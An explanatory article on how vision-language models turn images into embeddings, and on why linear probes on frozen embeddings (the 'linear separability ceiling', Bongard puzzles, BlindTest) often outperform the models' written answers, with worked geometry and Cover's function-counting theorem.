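# Linear separability of frozen embeddings in vision-language models: what a model represents and what it outputs

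## How a vision-language model gets from an image to an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text as output. For example, given a photograph of a boat and a question about how many people are on board, it writes a reply. Before it writes the first word, the model turns the photograph into long lists of numbers. Anyone with access to the model's internals can copy these numbers and study them separately. For instance, a researcher can test whether the numbers alone are enough to sort photographs by some rule, then compare the result with what the model writes when asked to do the same sorting.

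The accuracy of a model's written answers can differ a good deal from that of a classifier working on the model's representations of the same images. In *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2026) tested Phi-3.5-vision, a small open model from Microsoft, on 500 visual puzzles from the Bongard-OpenWorld collection. Each puzzle has six photographs that share a rule and six that break it, and the model has to say which group a thirteenth belongs to, so guessing gets half of them right. With one layout of the question, the model's written answers were right 59.0% of the time. A very simple classifier was right 84.0% of the time using only numbers that the model's own image-processing stage had produced from the same photographs, so it had no source of visual information that the model lacked.

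### From pixels to words

Most open vision-language models share a three-part design. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the parts as a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects them.

The vision encoder first cuts the image into small squares called patches. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels on a side, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one patch is 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. In the standard patch-based encoder Vo describes, the first step multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights to produce a new list of fixed length, then adds numbers that encode the patch's position in the image. Such a list of numbers is called a vector, and a vector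 that a model uses to encode an image or part of one is called an embedding.

At this point each embedding depends only on its own patch. The encoder then passes all the embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which uses self-attention to update every embedding with a weighted mixture of information from the others. After enough layers, the embedding at the position of a dog's ear can carry information about the whole dog, and perhaps about the bathtub the dog is standing in.

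The information in an encoder's embeddings depends on how the encoder was trained. Phi-3.5-vision uses the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14. CLIP's developers trained it on pairs of images and captions, adjusting the weights so that the vector for an image was close to the vector for its own caption and far from the vectors for other captions. Photographs that people would describe in similar words therefore tend to have similar vectors. The encoder already had this property before it was attached to the language model that generates Phi's answers.

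The projector then converts the encoder's vectors to the length the language model uses. A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector of a fixed length, and the encoder's vectors usually have a different length. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced a model called LLaVA, multiplies every image vector by a single trained matrix to produce a vector of the same length as a word embedding. Before its projection, Gemma 3 averages the 64 × 64 grid down to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 vectors per image instead of 4,096.

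A single matrix can be enough to connect a network trained on pictures to a network trained only on text. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They took an image encoder and GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters, left both unchanged, and trained only a linear projection between them. With a CLIP encoder, the system scored 43.9 on a standard measure of caption quality, against 38.7 for a comparison system in which they had also trained parts of the encoder and the language model. With BEIT, an encoder trained on images alone, the score was 18.9, and one of the published captions described a giraffe as a peacock in a garden. With an encoder whose weights were random, the score was 5.0.

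The result suggests that the encoder's vectors already contain much of what a language model needs to describe a picture, in a form the model can use after a single matrix multiplication. The experiment does not show how well a language model can compare thirteen pictures using the same vectors, which is a much harder task than describing one.

Once projected, the image vectors (often called visual tokens) join the text tokens in one sequence. The language model runs this sequence through its own layers (34 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3) and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. If v stands for the visual tokens and t₁, t₂, … for the text tokens, each step computes p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v), the probability of the next token given the image and all the text so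 far.

Gemma 3 uses 256 positions per image, so the thirteen photographs in a Bongard puzzle fill 3,328 positions in its sequence. Vompa and colleagues prompted the model to conclude with just one of two short labels, "cat_1" or "cat_2", so its answer depends on which label it assigns the higher probability as the continuation.

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pre-training phase in which the developers calculated Phi-3.5-vision's loss only on text tokens. This kind of training adjusts the vectors at image positions to help predict later text, without directly optimizing them to separate different kinds of images.

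### Where the vectors come out

Researchers can copy vectors out of a vision-language model at two natural places. Vision embeddings are the vectors that leave the vision encoder, before the language model processes them. Final embeddings are the vectors at the language model's last layer, taken from the positions that the image occupies in the sequence. The model's written answer comes after both and can be marked right or wrong.

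The important difference between the two sets of vectors is that only the final embeddings depend on the rest of the prompt. The encoder processes each photograph separately, so the vision embeddings of the query photograph contain no information about the other twelve photographs or the question, and rewording the prompt does not change them. The final embeddings have passed through layers that mix in information from elsewhere in the sequence, so the same photograph can have quite different final embeddings under two prompts.

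Not all vision-language models have image embeddings that can be read both after the vision stage and at the language model's last layer. In models with cross-attention, such as Flamingo, extra layers inside the language model let the text positions draw on the image, so the image has no positions of its own to read at the last layer. Early-fusion models such as Chameleon build a joint representation from the raw inputs, so they have no separate vision stage to read. Vompa and colleagues therefore restrict their method to late-fusion models, in which the initial visual representation can be isolated.

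### Points, boundaries and probes

A single image yields hundreds of vectors, but a classifier that compares images needs one vector per image. The usual solution is mean pooling, which averages the vectors. For example, the mean of (2, 0) and (4, 2) is (3, 1). Averaging discards the order of the vectors, and so any direct record of where things were in the image. The average can preserve the fact that a man is to the left of a horse only if the encoder has already included that information in the individual vectors.

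To compare two pooled vectors, researchers commonly use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. Two vectors that point the same way, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), have a cosine similarity of 1. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), have a similarity of 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions have a similarity of −1.

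If each embedding had only two numbers, every image could be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. Suppose six photographs of dogs are plotted in red and six of cats in blue. If the red dots are towards the upper left and the blue ones towards the lower right, a straight line can divide them, and the two sets are linearly separable. If the red dots are instead in the upper left and lower right corners and the blue ones are in the other two, no straight line can divide them, even though the pattern is simple. The positions of the dots still contain the information needed to tell dogs from cats, but extracting it takes something more complicated than a straight line.

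Real embeddings have a thousand numbers or more, so the boundary between two groups of images is a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space in two. It contains every point x for which w · x + b = 0, where w is a fixed vector and b a fixed number. A linear classifier computes w · x + b for a new image and uses the sign to assign the image to a group. In eleven dimensions or more, a hyperplane can split twelve points into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie in a flat subspace of ten or fewer dimensions. Separating the twelve example photographs of a Bongard puzzle is therefore easy, and the meaningful test is whether the boundary puts a thirteenth photograph, which was not used to draw it, on the correct side.

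A linear probe is a linear classifier used to test whether a distinction can be read from a model's embeddings. The model stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change. The probe in the Phi experiment is very simple. It averages the embeddings of each group of six and assigns the query to the group whose average has the higher cosine similarity to the query's embedding.

The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network and insisted that the measurements must not affect the network itself. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each of a series of layers in ResNet-50, a trained image-recognition network, to predict the photograph's category. The error rate was 99% on raw pixels and 94% after the first block of layers, then fell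 almost without interruption to 31% after the last.

A distinction can become easier for a linear probe to detect in later layers, even though each layer receives only what the previous one passes on and no new information about the photograph enters along the way. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion. The image file printed as hexadecimal code contains more information than the displayed picture, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion quickly enough to run away. A linear probe measures how accessible a distinction is, not whether the information is present.

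The same paper shows that a probe's success may not be due to what the network has learned. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2% before any training, when the weights were still random.

Vision researchers routinely grade an image encoder by freezing it, training a linear classifier, or probe, on its embeddings of labelled photographs, and reporting the probe's accuracy as the encoder's score. The same test works on the encoder inside a vision-language model. The difference is that this model also gives its own answers, which can be compared with the probe's.

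### Bongard problems in photographs

Bongard problems are named after Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist whose book on pattern recognition appeared in English in 1970. Each of his original puzzles has six simple line drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state the rule that the left set follows and the right set breaks. The versions used with vision-language models replace the drawings with photographs. The model is given positive images that follow the rule and negative images that break it, and has to classify a query image as positive or negative.

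An image's label in such a puzzle depends on the rule. A photograph of a woman riding a bicycle is positive if the rule is "riding a bicycle" and negative if the rule is "repairing a bicycle", so labeling it requires working out the rule from the other twelve images. The difficulty of this depends mostly on the negatives. If the positives show running animals and the negatives show kitchens, detecting animals is enough to tell them apart, without recognizing that the animals are running.

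*Bongard-OpenWorld* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) contains about 1,010 problems, each with its own concept. Most of the concepts come from a huge set of web captions. People wrote the remaining quarter or so, which require some knowledge of the world, such as "a plate of high-calorie food" or "a building in US capital". For the negatives, ChatGPT rewrote each concept into ten sentences that only partly overlap with it, and annotators then searched the web for matching images. A good negative for "animals are running" would show animals doing something else. ChatGPT also added irrelevant objects and attributes to the descriptions of the positives, so that the six positives would have less in common apart from the concept.

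Annotators proposed several candidate queries for each problem. Wu and colleagues computed CLIP embeddings and kept as the positive query the candidate furthest from the average of the positives. They picked the negative query in a similar way. Because Phi-3.5-vision's encoder is also a CLIP model, this comes close to selecting the images on which a classifier based on averages should do worst. The probe can still classify such an image correctly, since a photograph can be far from the average of its own group and even further from the average of the other. If anything, though, the selection made the questions harder for the probe, which scored 84.0% on Phi's embeddings, compared with 91.0% for human participants.

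The second dataset, *Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022), is older and more regular. HOI stands for human-object interaction, and every concept consists of a person, an action and an object, such as a person washing a dog. The negatives always show the same kind of object with a different action, such as a person walking or feeding a dog. *Bongard-HOI* also crops each photograph to a single interaction, so that the rest of the scene doesn't interfere. An encoder that registers objects well and actions poorly will find little in these images to separate positives from negatives, which makes *Bongard-HOI* the harder test of what an embedding contains.

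Jiang and colleagues divided their problems into four test sets, according to whether the action and the object had appeared in the training problems. This division matters much less for a frozen model that hasn't been trained on the dataset than for one that has. Human testers scored 91.42%, which is slightly inflated because Jiang and colleagues had first removed the roughly 2.5% of test problems on which all three assigned people got the query wrong.

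Vompa and colleagues use both datasets in the same format, with six positives, six negatives and one query per problem. They test on 500 problems from Bongard-OpenWorld and 800 from Bongard-HOI (200 from each of its four test sets).

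## How linear separability is scored

A simple classifier scored 84.0% on Phi-3.5-vision's embeddings. Vompa and colleagues call this kind of score the linear separability ceiling (LSC). It is the share of puzzles in which a nearest-centroid probe, using only the vision embeddings, puts the query photograph in the correct group. The probe uses each group's centroid, the average of its embeddings, as a prototype of the group.

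### From thirteen photographs to one verdict

The calculation for a single Bongard puzzle goes like this:

1. Run each of the thirteen photographs through the vision encoder and copy the vision embeddings.
2. Mean-pool each photograph's embeddings into one vector.
3. Divide each of these vectors by its length, so that it has length 1.
4. Average the six positive vectors to get the positive centroid, and the six negative vectors to get the negative centroid.
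5. Compute the cosine similarity between the query's vector and each centroid, and assign the query to the group with the higher similarity.

With Phi's embeddings, this procedure was correct on 420 of the 500 Bongard-OpenWorld puzzles, an accuracy of 84.0% (95% confidence interval: ±3.2 percentage points).

The scaling in step 3 stops any one photograph from dominating its group's centroid. Without it, if one photograph's vector had length 10 and the other five had length 1, the centroid would point mostly towards the long one.

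The probe has no weights to fit and starts afresh with every puzzle, so the LSC summarizes 500 small classifiers, each with its own boundary. The same photograph of a man on a bicycle could therefore be positive in one puzzle and negative in another. The vision embeddings don't depend on the wording of the prompt, so Phi's LSC on these puzzles is 84.0% under all four prompt layouts that Vompa and colleagues tried.

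### Why the rule is linear

Nothing in the five steps mentions a hyperplane, but the procedure draws one. Let p and n be the positive and negative centroids, scaled to length 1, and let q be the query's vector, also of length 1. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is just their dot product, so the probe assigns the query to the positives when

q · p > q · n

which is the same condition as

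q · (p − n) > 0

This is a linear classifier, w · x + b, with w = p − n and b = 0. The boundary is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to p − n, and every point on it makes the same angle with both centroids.

Here is an example with two numbers per embedding and two photographs per group. The positives are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the negatives are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the query is (0.6, 0.8). All five vectors already have length 1. The positives average to (0.9, 0.3) and the negatives to (−0.3, 0.9). Both averages have a length of about 0.949, so scaling them to length 1 gives p ≈ (0.949, 0.316) and n ≈ (−0.316, 0.949). The two similarities are

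q · p ≈ 0.6 × 0.949 + 0.8 × 0.316 ≈ 0.82

q · n ≈ 0.6 × (−0.316) + 0.8 × 0.949 ≈ 0.57

so the query is positive. The subtraction gives the same verdict in one step: p − n ≈ (1.265, −0.632), and its dot product with the query is about 0.25, which is above 0. On paper, the boundary is the line y = 2x. Both positives and the query are below it, and both negatives are above it.

A probe that used straight-line distance to the unscaled averages would also be linear. If c₊ and c₋ are those averages, the query is closer to c₊ when 2q · (c₊ − c₋) > |c₊|² − |c₋|², because the q · q terms cancel. Unlike the cosine version, this rule has a constant on the right, which can move the boundary away from the origin. An average of unit vectors is shorter when the vectors point in more varied directions, so this version accounts for how scattered each group is, while the cosine version ignores it. In the example,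 the two averages are equally long, so the constant is 0 and both versions give the same line.

The score records only which side of the boundary the query is on. A query with q · (p − n) = 0.25 counts the same as one with 0.001. Two encoders could therefore have the same LSC even if one placed most queries well inside the correct half of the space and the other placed them barely across the boundary. Similarly, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) argue in *A Geometric Measure of Linear Separability for Neural Representations* that, for neural classifiers in general, predictive scores alone do not describe the geometry of the classes.

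### Why only the thirteenth photograph counts

The LSC score excludes the twelve examples because a hyperplane can nearly always separate them in 1,024 dimensions, a common size for image embeddings.

The reason is a matter of counting. There are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to label twelve points as positive or negative. The number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can produce depends on the dimension of the space, and Cover's function-counting theorem gives it exactly. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credited the theorem to several earlier mathematicians and used it to study what a linear classifier can learn. For m points in d dimensions, the count is

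C(m, d) = 2 × [ (m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose d−1) ]

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The theorem requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

For twelve points in two dimensions (d = 2), the formula gives 2 × (1 + 11) = 24, so a line through the origin can produce only 24 of the 4,096 labellings. In six dimensions the count is 2,048, exactly half. In twelve dimensions it reaches 4,096, so every labelling is separable in twelve or more dimensions, including 1,024. A hyperplane that doesn't have to pass through the origin has one more adjustable parameter, so it can separate every labelling in only eleven dimensions.

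Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Suppose a hyperplane separates the points so far. If some hyperplane that produces the same labelling also passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the number of labellings that double is C(m, d − 1), and

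C(m + 1, d) = C(m, d) + C(m, d − 1)

For two points in a plane, all 4 labellings are possible. For three, the recursion gives 4 + 2 = 6 out of 8. If the points are arrows at 0°, 60° and 120°, the two missing labellings are those that separate the middle arrow from the outer two, which no line through the origin can do.

A hyperplane with normal vector w separates twelve points in 1,024 dimensions if w · x = 1 for every positive point x and w · x = −1 for every negative one. These are twelve equations with 1,024 unknowns, and they always have a solution if the twelve vectors are linearly independent. A hyperplane would therefore separate the two groups perfectly even if a coin toss decided each photograph's label.

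Separating the examples doesn't determine the query's label either. Hyperplanes can produce all 8,192 labellings of the thirteen points, so for any labelling of the twelve examples, some separating hyperplanes make the query positive and others make it negative. Cover calls such a point ambiguous. He showed that with random labels, a new point is always ambiguous until the examples outnumber the dimensions, and usually remains ambiguous for some way beyond that.

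The LSC avoids this problem by always placing the boundary midway between the two centroids and scoring only a photograph that wasn't used to compute them. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the expected score would be 50% in any number of dimensions. Phi's 84.0% is therefore evidence that photographs following the same rule tend to have similar vision embeddings.

Cover explicitly left this bunching by category out of his analysis. *Curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern-recognition website 37steps, objects that such theories treat all labellings as equally probable, which is never true of real categories, and concludes that the theories are "almost of no use to pattern recognition". That seems too harsh here. The theorem can't predict how well a probe will do on a new photograph, but it shows that perfect separation of the twelve examples is worthless as evidence.

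Real data can also violate the assumption of general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the assumption usually fails when data are concentrated on a low-dimensional structure, and they prove bounds for that case. If the points span only r dimensions, the number of separable labellings is at most the count for r dimensions, however large the surrounding space. For example, twelve embeddings in a six-dimensional subspace would have at most 2,048 separable labellings of the 4,096 possible. This limit applies only if the embeddings lie exactly in the subspace. Embeddings that are merely close to it can still be linearly independent, and then every labelling is separable, though perhaps by a very narrow gap.

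Some researchers score whether a whole set can be separated, and the width of the gap then matters. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) reports such a test on Winoground, a benchmark in which each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. For each of 400 items, the researchers fitted a support vector classifier to several variants of the two captions. This classifier looks for the boundary with the widest empty strip (the margin) around it. An item counted as separable only if the classifier labelled every variant correctly. With CLIP embeddings, 3.5% of items were separable, with an average margin of 0.13. Embeddings from an older model, LXMERT, were separable with a margin of at least 1.0 from the sixth layer on.

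CLIP's score of 3.5% is surprisingly low, because Cover's theorem implies that a handful of captions in a space of hundreds of dimensions should nearly always be separable. The classifier's settings probably explain this. They penalized errors heavily but did not forbid them, so where the two sets of captions almost coincided, the classifier could misclassify a caption to avoid an extremely narrow margin. If so, the score measures how often a reasonably wide margin exists, which is more informative than separability alone but still doesn't predict how a new item would be classified.

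### Why the "ceiling" is not a ceiling

Vompa and colleagues introduce the LSC as a measure of the best performance a linear classifier can achieve on a model's visual embeddings. They calculate it as the accuracy of one linear classifier, which they chose for its simplicity. Other linear classifiers can be more accurate, so the LSC isn't the best possible performance.

The boundary between two centroids is not always the best linear boundary. For example, six embeddings might lie on a circle of radius 1, with positives at 0°, 0° and 80° and negatives at 100°, 110° and 120°. The vertical axis separates them perfectly, with all the positives to the right and all the negatives to the left. But because two of the three positives are at 0°, the positive centroid is at about 24°. The negative centroid is at 110°, so the probe's boundary is halfway between, at about 67°. The probe misclassifies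 the positive at 80°, which is 56° from its own centroid and only 30° from the other. It would also misclassify a new positive at 85°, which the vertical axis would classify correctly.

The failure occurs because the positive group is unevenly spread. A centroid represents a group well if its members are scattered evenly around a typical case, and less well if most are close together and a few are far away. In a Bongard puzzle about "a plate of high-calorie food", five burgers and one bowl of ice cream might form an uneven group.

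Highleyman (1962) defined the optimum linear decision function as the one with the smallest expected loss among all linear decision functions. Finding it requires either knowing how the embeddings in each group are distributed or having enough examples to estimate this, and twelve photographs are not enough for either.

Even the accuracy of the best possible linear boundary would be an upper limit only for linear classifiers. The language model that receives the image vectors is non-linear, so it could use patterns that no flat boundary can divide, such as two classes that each occupy a pair of opposite corners of a square.

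Phi's answers can exceed its LSC after a little training. Vompa and colleagues added a fixed instruction and 100 trainable vectors to the end of the prompt, and trained only those vectors. Phi's written answers on Bongard-OpenWorld then reached 94.2%, against an LSC of 84.2%. The additions came after the photographs in the prompt and could not change the image vectors, so the encoder's output must have held more usable information than the probe extracted. LSC is therefore not an upper limit on how well the model can answer, but this result doesn't show that the extra ten points required non-linear processing. A better-placed linear boundary or access to the vectors before pooling might have gained some of those points.

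### What pooling does to the score

The language model receives hundreds of vectors per photograph, in order, while the probe receives only their average. Suppose an encoder produced just two vectors per image, one for the left half and one for the right, and used (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for a cat. A picture with the dog on the left and the cat on the right would give (1, 0) then (0, 1), and swapping the animals would reverse the order. Both pictures average to (0.5, 0.5), so no classifier, linear or not, could tell them apart from their averages, but a language model that received the two vectors in order could.

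Real encoders are less extreme, because each vector can carry some record of where it came from. Pooling can still weaken a small detail. If a toothbrush affected only 4 of an image's 256 vectors, those 4 would contribute 1.6% of the average. The LSC for a rule such as "brushing with a toothbrush" could then be low even if those 4 vectors represented the toothbrush perfectly.

Pooling can also help the probe. Averaging k vectors that contain independent random noise reduces the noise by a factor of √k, so an average over 256 vectors has a sixteenth of the noise of a single one. Vompa and colleagues tested this on Bongard-HOI by mixing random noise into the vectors that leave Phi's projector. When each vector was 20% original and 80% noise, the pooled probe still scored 71.4%, against 71.9% without noise. The accuracy of Phi's written answers fell to 2.6%, far below chance, presumably because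 most of its replies no longer contained a valid label. The probe dropped to chance only when the vectors were pure noise.

The probe and the language model can therefore extract different information from the same vectors. The probe can easily detect a weak signal spread over hundreds of positions, which may be hard for the model to use. It can also fail to detect a strong signal whose meaning depends on its position, even when the model uses that signal easily. Vompa and colleagues also tried max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each coordinate, but chose the mean because it takes little compute and approximately preserves the angles that cosine similarity measures.

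### Centroids compared with nearest neighbours

An even simpler probe, the nearest-neighbour probe, would skip averaging each group and copy the label of whichever of the twelve examples is most similar to the query. In the worked example with the query at (0.6, 0.8), the closest photograph is the positive at (0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.96, so this probe gives the same label as the centroid probe.

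The nearest-neighbour and centroid probes can disagree. With the uneven group on the circle, a new positive at 85° is only 5° from the positive at 80°, so the nearest-neighbour probe classifies it correctly, but the centroid probe doesn't. However, the nearest-neighbour rule isn't linear, because its boundary runs outwards from the centre of the circle at 90° and 240°, and these two rays don't form a straight line.

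This flexibility comes at a price, because the verdict depends on one photograph. If one of the negatives happens to have the same snowy background as the query, that can be enough to decide the answer. Averaging six photographs dilutes such accidents. Vompa and colleagues compared the two probes on the vision embeddings of seven models, including Mistral's Pixtral, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and the open InternVL family:

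| Model | OpenWorld: nearest neighbour | OpenWorld: centroid | HOI: nearest neighbour | HOI: centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision | 78.8% | 84.0% | 64.9% | 71.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 70.4% | 76.0% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.8% | 89.6% | 69.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.2% | 88.6% | 68.4% | 73.4% |
| InternVL 14B | 69.4% | 70.2% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 81.0% | 88.2% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
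| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 79.0% | 87.0% | 69.2% | 72.0% |

The centroid probe scored higher in all fourteen comparisons, by 0.5 to 11.8 points. Many of the differences are small relative to the uncertainty. The 95% intervals are clearly separate in only five comparisons, and for Phi on OpenWorld, the intervals around 78.8% and 84.0% overlap. But both probes classified the same queries, and a consistent advantage across fourteen comparisons is unlikely to be luck, even though models from the same family may share similar encoders.

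The advantage only partly carries over to the final embeddings. There, the nearest-neighbour probe did better in five of the fourteen comparisons, including Gemma 3 4B on OpenWorld, where it scored 81.6% against 76.6%. One possible reason is that the language model's layers leave photographs of the same kind close together in small clusters but don't gather the whole group around one centre.

The choice of probe thus changes the score by several points for the same model and photographs. If Vompa and colleagues had defined the LSC with nearest neighbours, Gemma 3 4B's LSC on OpenWorld would have been 77.8% instead of 89.6%, and its written answers could have exceeded it with much lower accuracy.

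### Twelve labels or thousands

Researchers usually train a linear probe, as Alain and Bengio did, on hundreds or thousands of labelled images, searching for the weights w and the constant b that fit the labels best. Logistic regression converts w · x + b into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x+b)), and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Ridge regression sets a target of 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, then minimizes

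Σ (w · xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ|w|²

where yᵢ is the target for image i, and the penalty λ discourages large weights.

Training lets the probe learn which directions in the embedding matter. Suppose the first of two numbers in an embedding records whether a photograph was taken outdoors (positive values) or indoors (negative values), and the second records whether the person is riding a bicycle (1) or repairing it (−1). A puzzle on riding has its positives outdoors, at (3, 1) and (5, 1), and its negatives indoors, at (−3, −1) and (−1, −1). The query shows someone riding in an indoor velodrome, at (−4, 1). Scaled to length 1 and averaged, the examples give centroids of about (0.96, 0.26) and (−0.83, −0.51). The query's similarities to them are about −0.88 and 0.70, so the centroid probe wrongly classifies it as a negative by a wide margin. The encoder has recorded the action perfectly, but the setting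 varies more and dominates the similarities. A probe trained on a thousand photographs, with riding and repairing both indoors and outdoors, would learn to put almost all its weight on the second number.

Ridge regression is nearly the same as the centroid rule when λ is very large and the two groups are equal in size, because its weights then point in almost the same direction as the difference between the group averages. As λ shrinks, the probe gives less weight to directions in which the embeddings vary for reasons unrelated to the label, but estimating that variation takes far more than twelve photographs.

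Trained probes also need to be tested on held-out images. With 1,024-dimensional embeddings, logistic regression fits 1,025 parameters, including the constant. Cover calculated that a linear classifier can separate about two random patterns per adjustable weight before perfect separation becomes less likely than not, which would be roughly 2,050 images here. Perfect separation of 1,000 training images is therefore not evidence that the embeddings represent the classes, since a probe would probably separate them even if the labels were random. Häberle and Bölcskei show that the capacity is smaller for data with low-dimensional structure. It is twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any of the components that make up the data, so embeddings confined to a single 100-dimensional subspace would have a capacity of about 200 images.

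Given enough labels, a trained probe can find a direction in the embedding that tracks a given distinction, however faint, if one exists. The centroid probe detects the distinction only if it is prominent enough to show up in the averages of six photographs per group. An encoder can therefore pass with a trained probe and fail with the centroid probe, as in the velodrome example.

The second kind of test is the practical one for Bongard-OpenWorld because nearly every puzzle has its own concept, and six positives are too few to train a probe for "a building in US capital". The centroid probe also uses the same twelve labelled examples that the model receives. A probe trained on a thousand labelled photographs of people riding and repairing bicycles uses information about the rule that the model never received. If it outperforms the model's written answers, the extra labels may be part of the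 reason, and researchers need control tasks to judge how much of its accuracy comes from the embeddings rather than the training.

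## The same comparison on other visual tasks

Phi-3.5-vision's embeddings support better answers to Bongard puzzles than the model gives, and researchers have found similar gaps in other models and on other tasks, which involve touching circles, dog breeds, diagrams and tilted surfaces. Most of these gaps are harder to interpret than the one on Bongard puzzles, because the probe usually learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled images that the model never receives. On some tasks, the written answers are more accurate than the probe.

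### Circles and crossing lines

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested models on BlindTest, a benchmark of seven tasks that involve little more than lines, circles, squares and letters. In one task, the model has to say whether two filled circles overlap. In another, it counts how many times two lines cross in a chart. Four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 58.07% over the seven tasks. The expected score for a person was 100%.

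To find out whether the vision encoders caused the errors, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues examined Phi-3.5-vision and the 0.5-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, two small open models whose internals they could read. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder is a variant of SigLIP, which, like CLIP, is trained on images paired with text. They averaged each image's patch vectors just before the projector and trained a logistic-regression probe on the averages, using 8,880 labelled images for the circles and 4,410 for the lines.

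With Phi's embeddings, the probe gave the correct number of crossings (zero, one or two) for 99.47% of new charts, or all but 5 of 945. Phi's answers were right 33.14% of the time, no better than guessing among three options. On the circles, where guessing would be right half the time, the probe was right 99.82% of the time and Phi's answers 73.21%. With LLaVA-OneVision's embeddings, the probe made no mistakes on either task, while the model's answers were right 37.78% of the time for the lines and 83.63% for the circles. Probes placed just after the projector did equally well, so the projector had preserved the information.

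The models were tested on BlindTest's own images, and the probes on newly generated images of the same kind. More importantly, the probes were trained on labelled examples that the models were not given, although adding two worked examples to the prompt did not improve the models' accuracy.

The choice of training images also mattered. A probe trained only on circles overlapping or separated by 5% of their diameter was also perfect on circles further apart. When the training circles overlapped or were separated by 25% instead, the probe did badly on close ones. We would expect this if some direction in the embedding space tracks the distance between the circles. Many boundaries along that direction would separate examples at −25% (overlapping) from those at +25%, but only a few are close enough to zero to correctly classify circles that nearly touch.

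The wording of the questions probably didn't cause the models' errors, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting overlapping circles rose from 66% to 100% when Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved the circles apart.

### Probes at three stages

A gap between the encoder and the answer doesn't show where the model goes wrong. To find out, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes at three points in each model: the vision encoder's output, the projector's output, and the vectors of the language model's answer tokens. At each point they averaged the vectors and fitted a logistic regression. They compared these probes with the written answers of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT.

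Every task was a choice from a fixed list, such as fifteen dog breeds or the numbers one to four. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model:

| Task | Labelled training images | Probe: encoder | Probe: projector | Probe: output tokens | Written answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 2,100 | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 6.7% |
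| Dog breeds | 1,500 | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 6.7% |
| Bird species | 500 | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 6.7% |
| Counting one to four objects | 21,600 | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Left, right, above or below | 13,500 | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is small for everyday objects, larger for counting and largest for breeds and species. A bigger language model narrows the gap but doesn't close it. LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion parameters named the dog breed correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 91.0% for a probe on its encoder.

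Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the language model never learned to connect the image vectors with the names. Earlier work had shown that text-only language models are good at classifying fine-grained categories, so a lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause. But only about 1,100 of the 665,000 samples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 (0.17%) concern dog breeds. The encoder already separates the breeds well, so if this explanation is right, the probe learned from its 1,500 labelled dogs what the language model had not, which is the region of the embedding space that goes with each breed name.

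For LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, the probe on the output tokens usually scores close to the written answers. This is expected, because once the model has written "beagle", the vectors at that position represent the word "beagle", and the probe largely recovers the answer already given. For these models, the three probes therefore show only that the problem lies somewhere in the language model, between the projector and the answer. On bird species, however, the probe on InstructBLIP's output tokens scored 60.7% and its written answers 13.0%, which suggests that the output often contained the right species in a form the model failed to put into words.

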